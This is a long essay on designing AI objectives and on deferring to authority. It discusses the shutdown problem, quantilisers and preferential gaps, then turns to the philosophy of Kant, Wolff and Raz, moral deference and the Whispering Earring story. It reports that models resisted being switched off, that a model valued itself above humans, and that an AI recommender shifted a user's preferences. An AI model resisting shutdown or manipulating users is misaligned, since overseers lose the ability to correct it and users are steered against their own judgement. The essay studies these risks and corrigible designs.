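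An objective that rewarded finishing tasks but not obeying a stop instruction would produce this behaviour, though the experiment doesn't establish that the models had one. It does show that a machine can resist being switched off without any animal drive to survive. Russell's explanation is that a machine can't finish its task if it is switched off.

### Machines that are unsure of the objective

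Russell's remedy is to build machines that start out uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is worth 6, because they allow the action only when it is good. Even if they judge wrongly 10% of the time, deferring is worth

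$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 5,$$

so the machine still asks. It accepts the off switch because the person's decision tells it something it doesn't know.

Suppose the machine now has more evidence and assigns a 95% probability to the action being good. Acting at once is worth 9 and deferring to the same slightly unreliable person is worth 8.5, so the machine acts without asking. The main drawback of this design is that the machine defers less as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine with the wrong initial assumptions about a person's mistakes can observe all of that person's choices and still misread what they want.

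Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version for a machine that learns from a person's stated preferences. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty, deferring to the person is never the machine's best option. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred, whereas machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

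Asking also takes up the person's time. If a machine is penalised for each question, it will never ask when it is certain, even if the person makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their role as supervisors shouldn't penalise a machine for asking. That is reasonable advice for someone planning a holiday, but a self-driving car can't consult its passenger about every lane change.

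### Choosing at random from the better actions

Pursuing a bad objective less hard can also limit the damage it does. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by the objective. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions unchanged.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $p(a)$ is the ordinary probability of an action and $h(a)$ is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

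$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. In the worst case, the flawed objective ranks this action highest.

| How the machine chooses | Average score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary action | 50 | 1 |
| Top tenth | 95 | 10 |
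| Top hundredth | 99.5 | 100 |
| Highest score | 100 | 1,000 |

Choosing from the top tenth of actions gives most of the benefit with a hundredth of the maximiser's expected harm. Choosing the highest-scoring action instead gains 5 points but makes disaster certain. The bound on expected harm holds even if nobody knows which action is the disaster, so it is useful when the designer has forgotten some goods.

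The bound may still allow intolerable harm if the ordinary actions are already dangerous, because it permits up to ten times their expected harm. A quantiliser is also a poor choice when people want something that nobody would ordinarily do, such as an unusual proof. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If a disaster takes ten particular steps and the machine picks each one separately from the top tenth, the disaster can become up to ten billion times as likely as it ordinarily is. To avoid this, the machine would have to rank and pick whole plans, and it is harder to say which whole plans are ordinary.

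### Leaving gaps in a machine's preferences

Machines with preferential gaps can avoid money pumps by following a suitable policy, so designers could leave gaps on purpose. Elliott Thornley proposed this as a solution to the shutdown problem, which is to build a useful machine that neither prevents its off switch from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed. He had proved that a machine will try to keep the switch from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers it pressed. He also proved that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

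He proposes giving the machine preferences only between plans in which it is shut down at the same time. If an office assistant will run until noon either way, it prefers the plan that gets more work done by then. But it has no preference between a plan that ends at noon and one that ends at five, and adding a little extra work to either plan doesn't create one. It therefore has no reason to try to delay its shutdown.

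Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to machines that move between different kinds of task. Suppose an assistant scores 9 for an easy request and 5 for a hard one. If it maximises the total, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easy things. If its preferences had gaps between different sequences of requests, it would do its best at each request without trying to influence which ones it gets.

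A gap removes the machine's reason to block the switch but doesn't prevent it from doing so, so the machine needs a further rule against blocking it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it's unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no number of tasks can outweigh obeying it. A large bonus for obeying would not achieve this, because if obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, four tasks outweigh it. Absolute priority breaks the continuity axiom, as ranking a finger above any amount of chocolate does. Most absolute rules also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with a strict rule against killing could never drive to fetch a coffee, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an instruction to shut down is much clearer than most moral rules, and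 that people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

Wang wants machines to recognise hard choices, such as the one between a career in law and one playing the clarinet. A machine that maximises a weighted sum can't do this, because the sum always ranks the options or ties them. Listing every option that no alternative beats on all counts doesn't help either, because the list can include options that nobody finds it hard to choose between. For example, it could include both preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake, since the cake tastes better.

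Wang suggests giving the machine several reward models with slightly different weights, and having it prefer one option to another only when every model ranks them the same way. Models that put weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on security would rank law and the clarinet differently, so the machine would flag that choice as hard. This design applies to machines the set of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues used to represent people. Someone still has to choose the range of weights, and running several models is slower and more expensive than running one.

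Once the machine has flagged a hard choice, it can hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or settle it by revising its own objectives. Handing it over takes too long when the machine is driving in traffic. Picking at random is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but hardly for the one Sartre's pupil faced. Wang says that no known technology lets a machine revise its objectives as people do. A machine that could do so might drift away from what its users want.

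Training data in which people had to pick the better of two answers create another difficulty for these designs. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices like these can make a perfectly rational person look careless. Suppose someone who can't rank law and the clarinet has to pick one, and settles on a slightly different weight each time. If the weight on security averages 0.5 and typically varies by about 0.05, their choices come out like this:

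| Forced choice | How often the person takes the option named first |
|---|---|
| Improved law or law | 100% |
| Law or clarinet | 50% |
| Improved law or clarinet | 72% |

A machine that assumes the person has one utility function will conclude that they rank improved law above the clarinet but choose wrongly 28% of the time. Because they seem to make mistakes, it will have less reason to defer to them. The remedy is to let people say that they can't compare the options. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because most people aren't used to distinguishing incomparable options from equal ones, or from ones they are unsure about. But even a crude "can't compare" answer would probably do less damage than forcing a choice.

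### Whether language models have one utility function

Training might give a language model a utility function even though nobody writes one out for it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

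Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, chosen so that this formula would fit the answers as well as possible:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. A good fit means that a single noisy utility function describes the model's choices.

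The fit improved and the models became more decisive as they got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, whereas random preferences would do so a quarter of the time. Some of the models' preferences were alarming, such as when a model valued itself above humans. In a case study, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias.

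The low rate of circular preferences is less impressive because most random sets of three outcomes contain easy comparisons. Kenneth May asked students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, each better than the others in a different respect, and more than a quarter of the students had circular preferences. A comparable test of language models would use outcomes that were just as hard to rank.

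Forced choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences. A model with no preference between two outcomes must still answer "A" or "B", and the formula treats an even split as two nearly equal utilities. Combining answers from the two presentation orders creates a similar ambiguity, because a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent.

A sharper test would use improved versions of both options. Suppose a model always chooses the improved version of a law or clarinet career over the original, but splits about evenly between law and the clarinet no matter which of the two is improved. No averages and variances in the formula can produce that pattern, so it would be evidence against a single utility function.

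Wang objects to such tests more generally. In his view, a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would say. It isn't making a choice, because it has no stake in the wine or the architecture. He also reviews newer studies of how language models handle risk, losses and delays, and finds that all of them assume a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Other recent work covers conflicts between a model's principles, but principles can conflict even when one option is clearly better overall. According to Wang, no study has shown that a language model can identify incommensurable options.

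The objection about role-playing matters less for safety than for philosophy, because a model that consistently acts on the preferences of the character it plays still affects people. But those preferences might change when the prompt, and so the character, changes. If Heylighen is right that the goals come from the prompt, one model could behave as though it had many different utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues varied the framing of their questions but mostly measured stated preferences, so their results are better evidence that a model answers consistently than that a single goal lies behind everything it does.

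### The norms of a role or the preferences of a user

The designs so far change how hard a machine pursues an objective, or how many outcomes the objective ranks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers aim instead to align a system with the norms of its role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. They want the people affected to negotiate those norms.

They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they personally want. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard for good answers, even though developers describe the method as alignment with human preferences.

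The standard for a general assistant would be a good human assistant, who doesn't assume that what someone wants at work is also what they want at home. Such an assistant considers both a request and the values behind it, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm other people. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options but doesn't pretend to know which is better or try to optimise the person's life. It could tell Sartre's pupil how likely he was to reach England, and would then leave the choice to him.

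In reply, Wang defends preferences on the grounds that data about what people choose are plentiful, while the alternatives tend to rely more on experts and so are less democratic. Norms can also conflict. If someone with a weak heart asks for help training for a marathon, respect for their values favours helping and concern for their health favours refusing. The assistant then faces its own hard choice, which the norms don't resolve.

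The best argument for preferences is probably that they let users challenge whoever writes the norms. If users dislike what an assistant does for them, that is evidence that the norms are wrong. This works only if developers keep asking people. Smart and colleagues note that researchers increasingly replace human raters with synthetic data and language-model judges, and warn that this could remove other ways of contesting the values in these systems.

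Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this. They treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and their assistant still has to learn what each user wants. The remaining disagreement is about cases where a well-informed user still wants something that the role's norms forbid. If satisfying the preference would harm other people, the assistant should usually follow the norms. If it would affect only the user's own life, the case for following the preference is much stronger, because overriding it would give the people who wrote the norms control over that life.

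## Handing decisions to an authority

Someone who finds it hard to optimise their own life could let somebody else do it. In *An Answer to the Question* (1784), better known as "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant thought that most people already lived rather like this. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician to decide what they eat, and they need not think as long as they can pay. Kant called this immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from another, and blamed it on laziness and cowardice more than on a lack of intelligence. It tends to last because people who have never thought for themselves make mistakes when they try, and the mistakes frighten them out of trying again.

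Kant thought people could obey an authority and still judge for themselves. An officer on duty has to carry out orders and a citizen has to pay taxes, but both may still publish their criticisms. A pastor may teach church doctrines that he doubts, though he must resign if he finds that they contradict religion itself.

How much of their judgement people give up therefore depends on how they rely on someone else. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation. A patient who takes advice weighs the doctor's reasons and decides, so someone who follows every piece of advice, whatever they think of the reasons, is no longer just taking advice. A patient who defers comes to believe that the operation is best because the doctor believes it. One who obeys has the operation because the doctor said so, and may still think it a mistake, as Kant's officer might. One who delegates leaves the choice to the doctor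 and may never form a view, as when a surgeon finds something unexpected and has to decide what to do while the patient is asleep.

### Wolff's argument against obedience

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, argues that nobody can recognise an authority and remain autonomous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with free will and reason has a continuing duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means working out for themselves what they ought to do. A person who does this is autonomous.
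2. To obey is to do what someone says because they say it.
3. An authority is someone with a right to be obeyed.
4. So an autonomous person cannot accept that anyone has authority over them, and no state has a right to its citizens' obedience.

The definitions of obedience and authority are fairly ordinary, but they allow more compliance than one might expect. Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths. The passenger would do the same if another passenger were giving the orders and people were following them, so Wolff doesn't count this as obedience. An autonomous person may do nearly everything the law requires, but never simply because it is the law. They can learn about their duties from others by following an argument and seeing that it is valid, as mathematicians do, but not by trusting what they are told, as people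 trust an explorer's reports of places they haven't seen.

The weak point is the duty in the first premise. Most people would accept some duty to think about what they do, but Wolff needs a duty that nothing can outweigh. Yet he says it is reasonable to put oneself in a doctor's hands, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. If health can outweigh autonomy, it is hard to see why public safety never could. Wolff states the duty as achieving the highest possible degree of autonomy. But a patient who obeys a surgeon for a week may gain twenty years of making their own decisions, so someone who wanted as much autonomy as possible over a lifetime might obey quite often.

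The premise also leaves open whether people must judge every instruction for themselves or only whether its source is good enough to follow. A patient who looks up a surgeon's record uses their own judgement about the surgeon, but not about where to cut. Wolff would still say that the patient gives up autonomy in the operating theatre. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Wolff's argument against Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which following someone else can be a way of acting on one's own reasons.

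### Authority as a service

Raz calls his account of authority the service conception because he holds that an authority's job is to help the people it directs. Hershovitz (2003) explains the account's three theses in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*.

The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. For example, a doctor should prescribe what will cure the patient and ignore which company pays the best commission.

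According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person will probably conform better to their own reasons by following that authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. In Hershovitz's example, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so Eboo, a doctor, is an authority for him on which drug to take. Dave is also ill but is a doctor himself, so his mother, who likes to give folk remedies, is not an authority for him. Eboo might be an authority for Dave, even if Dave knows slightly more than he does, because people tend to judge their own illnesses badly. Authority can also come from the ability to coordinate people. For example, a government can have the authority to make everyone drive on the same side of the road without any special knowledge of which side is better.

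According to the pre-emption thesis, an order replaces some of a person's own reasons, whereas a request, such as one for help with the shopping, is one more reason to weigh against the others. If a doctor's instruction already takes the side effects into account, a patient who weighs them against it counts them twice. The patient may still think about the side effects, but shouldn't act on them.

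Raz's account answers Wolff by making the choice of whom to follow depend on a person's own reasons. Anyone who wants to direct a person's life must do better than the person would, judged by that person's reasons, on the kind of question at hand. This is a demanding test, and a highly intelligent director who served some other end would not pass it. If, as Raz thought, the reasons favour neither a career in law nor one as a clarinettist, no amount of knowledge would help a director choose between them, and the director could only end the person's hesitation.

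### When the person and the authority disagree

Pre-emption seems most questionable when a person has thought carefully and is convinced that the authority is wrong. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the person is right 70% of the time and the authority 90%, and that their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, the average results are:

| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
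| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of them, so

$$P(\text{authority right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

The person is right in about one disagreement in five, but knowing this doesn't help them if they can't tell which one. Following the authority every time gives 90 right answers, overriding it in every disagreement gives 70, and overriding it in a random half of the disagreements gives 80.

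The result doesn't depend much on whether the person and the authority make mistakes independently. If they are never wrong about the same question, the authority is right in 75% of disagreements. If the person shares all the authority's mistakes and adds some of their own, the authority is right in every disagreement. Any other pattern of errors gives a figure in between.

Overriding the authority makes sense if people know which questions they answer better than it does. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time on 40 of the 100 questions and about 53% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%, while the authority is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Trusting themselves on the 40 and the authority on the other 60 gives $38 + 54 = 92$ right answers, two more than always following the authority. This gain is easy to lose. If the person feels sure about those 40 questions but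 is right on only 80% of them, the same policy gives 86.

Some mistakes are also easy to spot. Raz compares checking an authority to checking a long sum. If exactly one number has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the error is obvious even if it is tiny. An error of thousands may go unnoticed until someone adds up the whole column again. Raz therefore allows that a clearly mistaken directive may not bind, but he doesn't say the same of every seriously mistaken one, since finding those would mean redoing the authority's work. A person may also know something that the authority doesn't, such as an allergy missing from their medical notes, and the authority's usual 90% is then no guide to their case.

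When one mistake would be worse than the other, it can make sense to act against the more likely answer. Suppose a doctor thinks a lump is harmless, the patient fears cancer, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. With the same figures, the chance of cancer is still about 21%, so a biopsy is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This applies when the authority answers a question of fact. A good doctor who advised against a biopsy would already have considered how bad each mistake would be.

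A person still ought to disobey some directives on moral grounds, even when they come from a normally reliable authority. *The Challenge and Possible Replies* considers whether such cases refute the pre-emption thesis. The cases do refute it if the moral reasons defeat a directive that was supposed to exclude them. A defender of Raz can say that whoever issued the directive had no authority in that case, or that the authority's directives never excluded moral reasons of that kind. Both replies are reasonable, but they require the person to keep noticing when a directive is seriously wrong.

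### Matters to decide for oneself

Raz added a condition unrelated to accuracy. On the matters in question, it must be better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself, unaided by authority (Raz, *The Problem of Authority*, 2006, quoted in McBride, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, 2011). A matchmaker who was right 90% of the time would fail this condition for anyone who thinks that choosing their own husband or wife matters more than having the best one.

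The condition doesn't list such matters. One way to identify them is to ask whether a correct choice would lose much of its value if someone else made it. The right dose of a drug works just as well whoever chose it. A friendship kept up on instruction is hardly the same friendship, and a religious belief held only because a director recommended it may not be what believers mean by faith. Careers are harder to classify. A shy student may be glad that a teacher more or less told them to study medicine, and may come to love it. Arranged marriages can go well too, so choosing for oneself isn't always essential even to intimate relationships. But in those cases the person usually has to make the choice their own later, which nobody else can do for them.

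Medical decisions often have two parts. One is factual, such as which drug will shrink a tumour. The other depends heavily on what the patient cares about, such as whether another six months of life is worth the treatment. A good doctor might direct the choice of drug but only inform the patient's decision about whether to take it.

Applying the condition to one choice at a time can also give the wrong result overall. It hardly matters who picks tonight's dinner, this week's route to work or the next book, so a person could reasonably hand over each of these choices. But someone who handed over ten thousand such choices might have very little left to decide. Mill's view that people develop by choosing would give a further reason to keep some of them, even when a director would choose better.

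### Knowing better and having a right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test can show at most that following someone is wise, not that we owe them obedience. In an example that McBride quotes, Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement and would do better by following a financial expert's instructions than by managing his own money. If he ignores her, he may be foolish, but he hasn't violated her rights. Someone with authority can hold people to account for disobeying, and her expertise doesn't give her that standing. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall calls the benefits of compliance "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority.

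Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that she meets his test. Once she names the best pension fund, Darwall can believe her, and he then knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he gains nothing by obeying her. McBride infers from Raz's reply that the person must also be able to know that the authority knows better.

This reply implies that a director whose only advantage was knowing what was best for a person would be an expert for that person to believe, but would have no claim to their obedience. Raz's clearer cases of authority involve coordinating people or fixing a boundary that reason leaves vague, such as an exact speed limit, and very little of a person's private life involves either.

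But people don't always act on what they know. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) discuss Darwall's example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. Darwall thinks the clock obviously has no authority. Star and Delmas reply with the example of someone who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. They argue that the coach's order to get up at seven does bind him, in the sense that he acts imprudently if he ignores it, even if nobody should blame him morally. Raz's answer about pensions doesn't fit this case well, because the client already knows he should get up and still does better by treating the order as settling the matter.

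A defender of Darwall could say that the coach has authority only because the client agreed to the arrangement. Star and Delmas imagine a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about someone and gives them a life-changing instruction. Most people would deny that the stranger has any authority, which Star and Delmas explain by the lack of well-founded trust rather than the lack of a contract. This explains why the person needn't listen at first, but many people would still tell the stranger to mind his own business after he had proved reliable, which suggests that consent matters as well as trust. Star and Delmas think these reactions may come from our usual ignorance of what is best for other adults, and would weaken if we really imagined a teacher who knew everything about a student's good. They add that such a teacher would often tell the student to decide alone.

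Hershovitz objects that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. Suppose a group of generals would set better taxes than an elected parliament. Citizens might conform better to their own reasons by following the generals, yet few would think that this gave the generals a right to rule. Raz could appeal to his other condition and say that it matters more for citizens to decide together than to have the best tax rates. This reply works, but then the reason for rejecting the generals isn't the quality of their decisions.

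Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, similarly denies that better judgement entitles anyone to direct others. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) defends Raz against him, arguing that Raz's account contains substantive limits on an authority's jurisdiction, although Raz set them out reluctantly. Hershovitz's later paper *The Role of Authority* (2010) argues that being able to do a useful job is never enough for authority, and that we should instead look at roles such as chef, teacher and parent and ask whether the practices that include them are justified. In *The Authority of Law* (2011), he suggests that the point of authority may be to make people accountable to one another. On that view, an app that chose perfectly would still lack authority unless people had good reason to create a practice in which they answered to it, and it is hard to see why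 they would for choices that affect only themselves.

### Deferring about right and wrong

People who happily defer to a doctor about medication often hesitate to defer to anyone about morality. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions. Someone unsure whether to eat a steak types in the question and accepts the answer. Something about this seems wrong to Howell and many others, even if the app is reliable. *A plea for moral deference* lists words philosophers have used for moral deference, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

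Sarah McGrath has argued that this reaction is a puzzle for anyone who thinks morality is objective. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them, and others should be able to learn from them as they do from geologists. McGrath has explored one possible explanation, which is that moral experts are hard to check. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but there is no independent record of the right answers in ethics, so nobody could establish that a moral authority was right 90% of the time.

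Howell doubts that this is the whole explanation. Few people can check a leading physicist's record either, and they trust physicists on other people's word. The unease also remains when there is no special reason for distrust. Howell imagines someone with "moral amnesia", who has lost their values and discovers that they used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for them simply to readopt the belief. If Howell is right, the difficulty would remain even if an ideal adviser were a better-informed version of the person it advised.

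Alison Hills thinks that a person who defers can gain moral knowledge but will usually lack understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose a user learns from the app that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason. The user may have no idea whether it is also wrong to hurt animals with no conception of themselves, and will then have to consult the app again.

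Howell accepts most of this but argues that people who defer lack more than understanding. His character Urkel reasons superbly from moral premises but has no moral intuitions, so he takes the premises from Google. Another character, Ursula, can't explain her actions very well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the feelings that go with it. Urkel understands more, yet Ursula seems better in an important way. On Howell's account, a belief someone holds by deference tends to be cut off from the rest of their character. They may know that suffering is bad without caring about it. They may also miss conflicts with their other beliefs, because they don't know what supports the new one.

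The unease depends on what a person defers about. Howell finds nothing troubling in accepting a scientist's word on whether certain animals can suffer and using it to decide what to eat. It is a little more troubling to ask a priest how to weigh two values one already holds, such as honesty and respect for one's parents, and worst to take the basic values themselves from the priest.

None of this shows that deferring is wrong, and David Enoch has argued that it is often required. When a choice could wrong other people, someone who refuses to follow a more reliable judge exposes them to a greater risk. With the figures used earlier, a person who decides alone will be wrong 30 times in 100 instead of 10, and other people will suffer from the extra 20 mistakes. Improving one's own moral understanding would be a rather self-indulgent justification for those mistakes.

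Suppose a voter has supported several wars and later judged each one a mistake, while a friend saw the mistakes at the time. The voter has good reason to defer to the friend about the next war. This case also partly answers the worry about checking an authority's reliability, because the voter can compare the friend's past views with the voter's own later judgements. The comparison is only as good as those judgements, but the voter has to rely on them anyway.

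Howell can agree with Enoch, because Howell criticises the character of a person who needs to defer, not the decision to defer. The sensible course is often to defer now and try to understand later. Enoch's argument depends on the risk to other people, so it supports following a better judge on whether to break a promise, but gives little support for following one on personal choices such as whether to become a clarinettist.

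### Artificial moral advisers

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser. The software would learn its user's moral values, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fitted those values, without the tiredness and partiality that distort human judgement. The user could ignore the recommendation. Someone who wanted to give to charity and cared most about animals, for example, could have the adviser read the accounts of hundreds of organisations.

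Most of this deference is the kind that troubles Howell least, because the adviser supplies facts and applies values the user already has. But an adviser that only applied its user's values would help a cruel person be cruel more consistently.

Kant's complaint about books and pastors may still apply, since a user who has entered their values could stop thinking about them. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers raised a similar worry in 2020 and proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question users about their reasons, point out gaps and leave the conclusion to them. This would fit Hills's view, because people who have to defend a position usually come to understand it better. Enoch has less reason to like it, because a poor reasoner may answer an hour of good questions and still reach a conclusion that harms someone else. The better design probably depends on the choice. A nurse with two minutes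 and a patient at risk needs a recommendation, while a person wondering how much they owe their parents has time for questions.

Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai argued in 2024 that these systems should inspire people to act well rather than serve as authorities, since telling people what to do may not make them want to do it. This fits Howell's point about beliefs that don't motivate the person who holds them. Yang is more hopeful, arguing in *Against Moral Deference* that artificial moral agents need not undermine phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. That is plausible for someone who uses a machine to gather facts or test an argument, but less so for someone in Urkel's position, who takes basic values from it.

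Anyone can now ask a chatbot a moral question and get a fluent answer. The imaginary Google Morals differs mainly in that its answers are guaranteed to be right. Even when it is sensible for each person to defer to a reliable adviser, the group can make worse decisions if everyone defers to the same one. Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will almost certainly be right. If they all instead follow one adviser that is right 90% of the time, each citizen becomes more reliable, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time. Real voters share newspapers and prejudices, so their judgments are far from independent and the loss would be smaller.

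### Whether the person stays responsible

Wolff holds that people can give up their autonomy but not their responsibility. Someone who accepts another's commands as final is still the one who acts on them. If a user follows an app's instruction to lie to a friend, the friend can complain to the user, and "the app told me to" is a weak excuse.

Responsibility in this sense doesn't determine how much blame a person deserves. Howell notes that we would hesitate to put the full blame on someone whose adviser deliberately misled them. A patient who chose a good doctor carefully and followed advice that was honestly mistaken may deserve none. The person who defers still has to explain what they did, and often they can say only that they had good reason to trust their adviser. That is enough to explain the dose of a drug, but it is much less satisfactory to a woman whose husband has left her on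 an adviser's recommendation and can't say why leaving was right.

For someone who always defers, much of the responsibility moves to earlier decisions, such as whom to follow, how carefully to check them and whether to continue. Wolff mentions that a person might obey every command except those requiring certain acts, such as killing. This kind of exception is a sensible safeguard. It is easy to apply to killing but harder to apply to cruelty or betrayal, because recognising them takes the judgement that the person has stopped using. Kant thought that people in this position become unable to use their understanding because nobody has let them try. If so, people who always defer remain responsible for refusing terrible instructions while becoming less able to recognise them.

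### Whether delegating everything can be autonomous

Howell sees no conflict between autonomy and deference, because a person can freely choose to defer and is then free to act on the answer or not. Gerald Dworkin goes further in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), which treats autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, someone who has thought hard about living under another's command and endorses it can be autonomous in doing so. A monk who takes a vow of obedience after years as a novice is a plausible example. Dworkin accepted that even a willing slave might qualify. If so, the objection to slavery has to rest on something other than autonomy, such as a view about what sort of life is fit for a person.

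Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. The reason for leaving people alone is to protect their liberty, which this contract would end. Mill's conclusion is about what others should enforce, so it is compatible with Dworkin's. A person might choose slavery autonomously and still have every right to leave later. Mill thought the same reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and that perhaps people should be able to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. Kant, who was stricter, allowed a person to postpone enlightenment for a short time but held that renouncing it altogether violates human rights, even when people renounce it only for themselves.

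The case for allowing total delegation is therefore strongest when the person can end it at any time, but they would also need to be able to tell when they should. A director that chose what they read and whom they met would influence the judgement they used to review it, as the AI system in Carroll and colleagues' example changed Bob until he approved of what it showed him. The review would be more reliable if the person kept some friends, some sources of information and the choice of standard for judging the director outside its control. These are substantial parts of a life, so a person who wants their delegation to remain autonomous over the years has good reason to keep it incomplete.

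## Whether a perfectly directed life is worth having

People often keep some choices back from a director as a precaution, in case it goes wrong and they can no longer tell. A director that never went wrong would remove that reason. If its advice always made the person happier than their own decisions would have, anything still wrong with their life would have to come from being directed.

### The Whispering Earring

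The writer Scott Alexander imagined a director like this in "The Whispering Earring", a short story he posted on his blog as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). The earring lies in the treasure vaults of a city called Til Iosophrang. When someone puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion.

From then on, the earring advises the wearer on decisions. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with, though not always the best possible, and its only aim is to make the wearer happy. If someone would be happiest doing a careless job and going home to bed, the earring recommends that. According to a book in the story that gives the histories of 274 wearers, none ever regretted following the advice, and anyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

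The earring begins with major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and the breakfast is exactly what the wearer wanted. Later it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, which correspond to individual muscle movements. The wearer starts responding without thinking, as people jump at a sudden shout. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large and happy families.

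A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion then investigates and confirms that the earring's first advice is always to take it off. The priests who prepare bodies for burial admit that the wearers' brains are deformed. The neocortex, which people use to reason and plan, has wasted away, and the parts that handle reflexes have swollen. Rachumion wears the earring for two hours and questions it, then takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the vaults.

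According to the records, everyone who disobeys the earring is supposed to regret it, yet the long-term wearers all disobeyed its first piece of advice and seem delighted with their lives. Perhaps the record-keepers didn't count the first suggestion. But the earring is never wrong, and it told each of these wearers that they would be better off without it. Its later advice doesn't contradict this, because each later suggestion improves one decision by someone who is already wearing the earring. Every suggestion could be an improvement even if a life without the earring would have been better overall.

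### Whether the wearer is still living the life

According to a reader in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, Alexander later wrote that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". Most people have read it as a warning about relying on something other than yourself. Another reader there says that reading is natural because the earring has a mind of its own, and because a person who reached equally good decisions by thinking would have exercised their brain.

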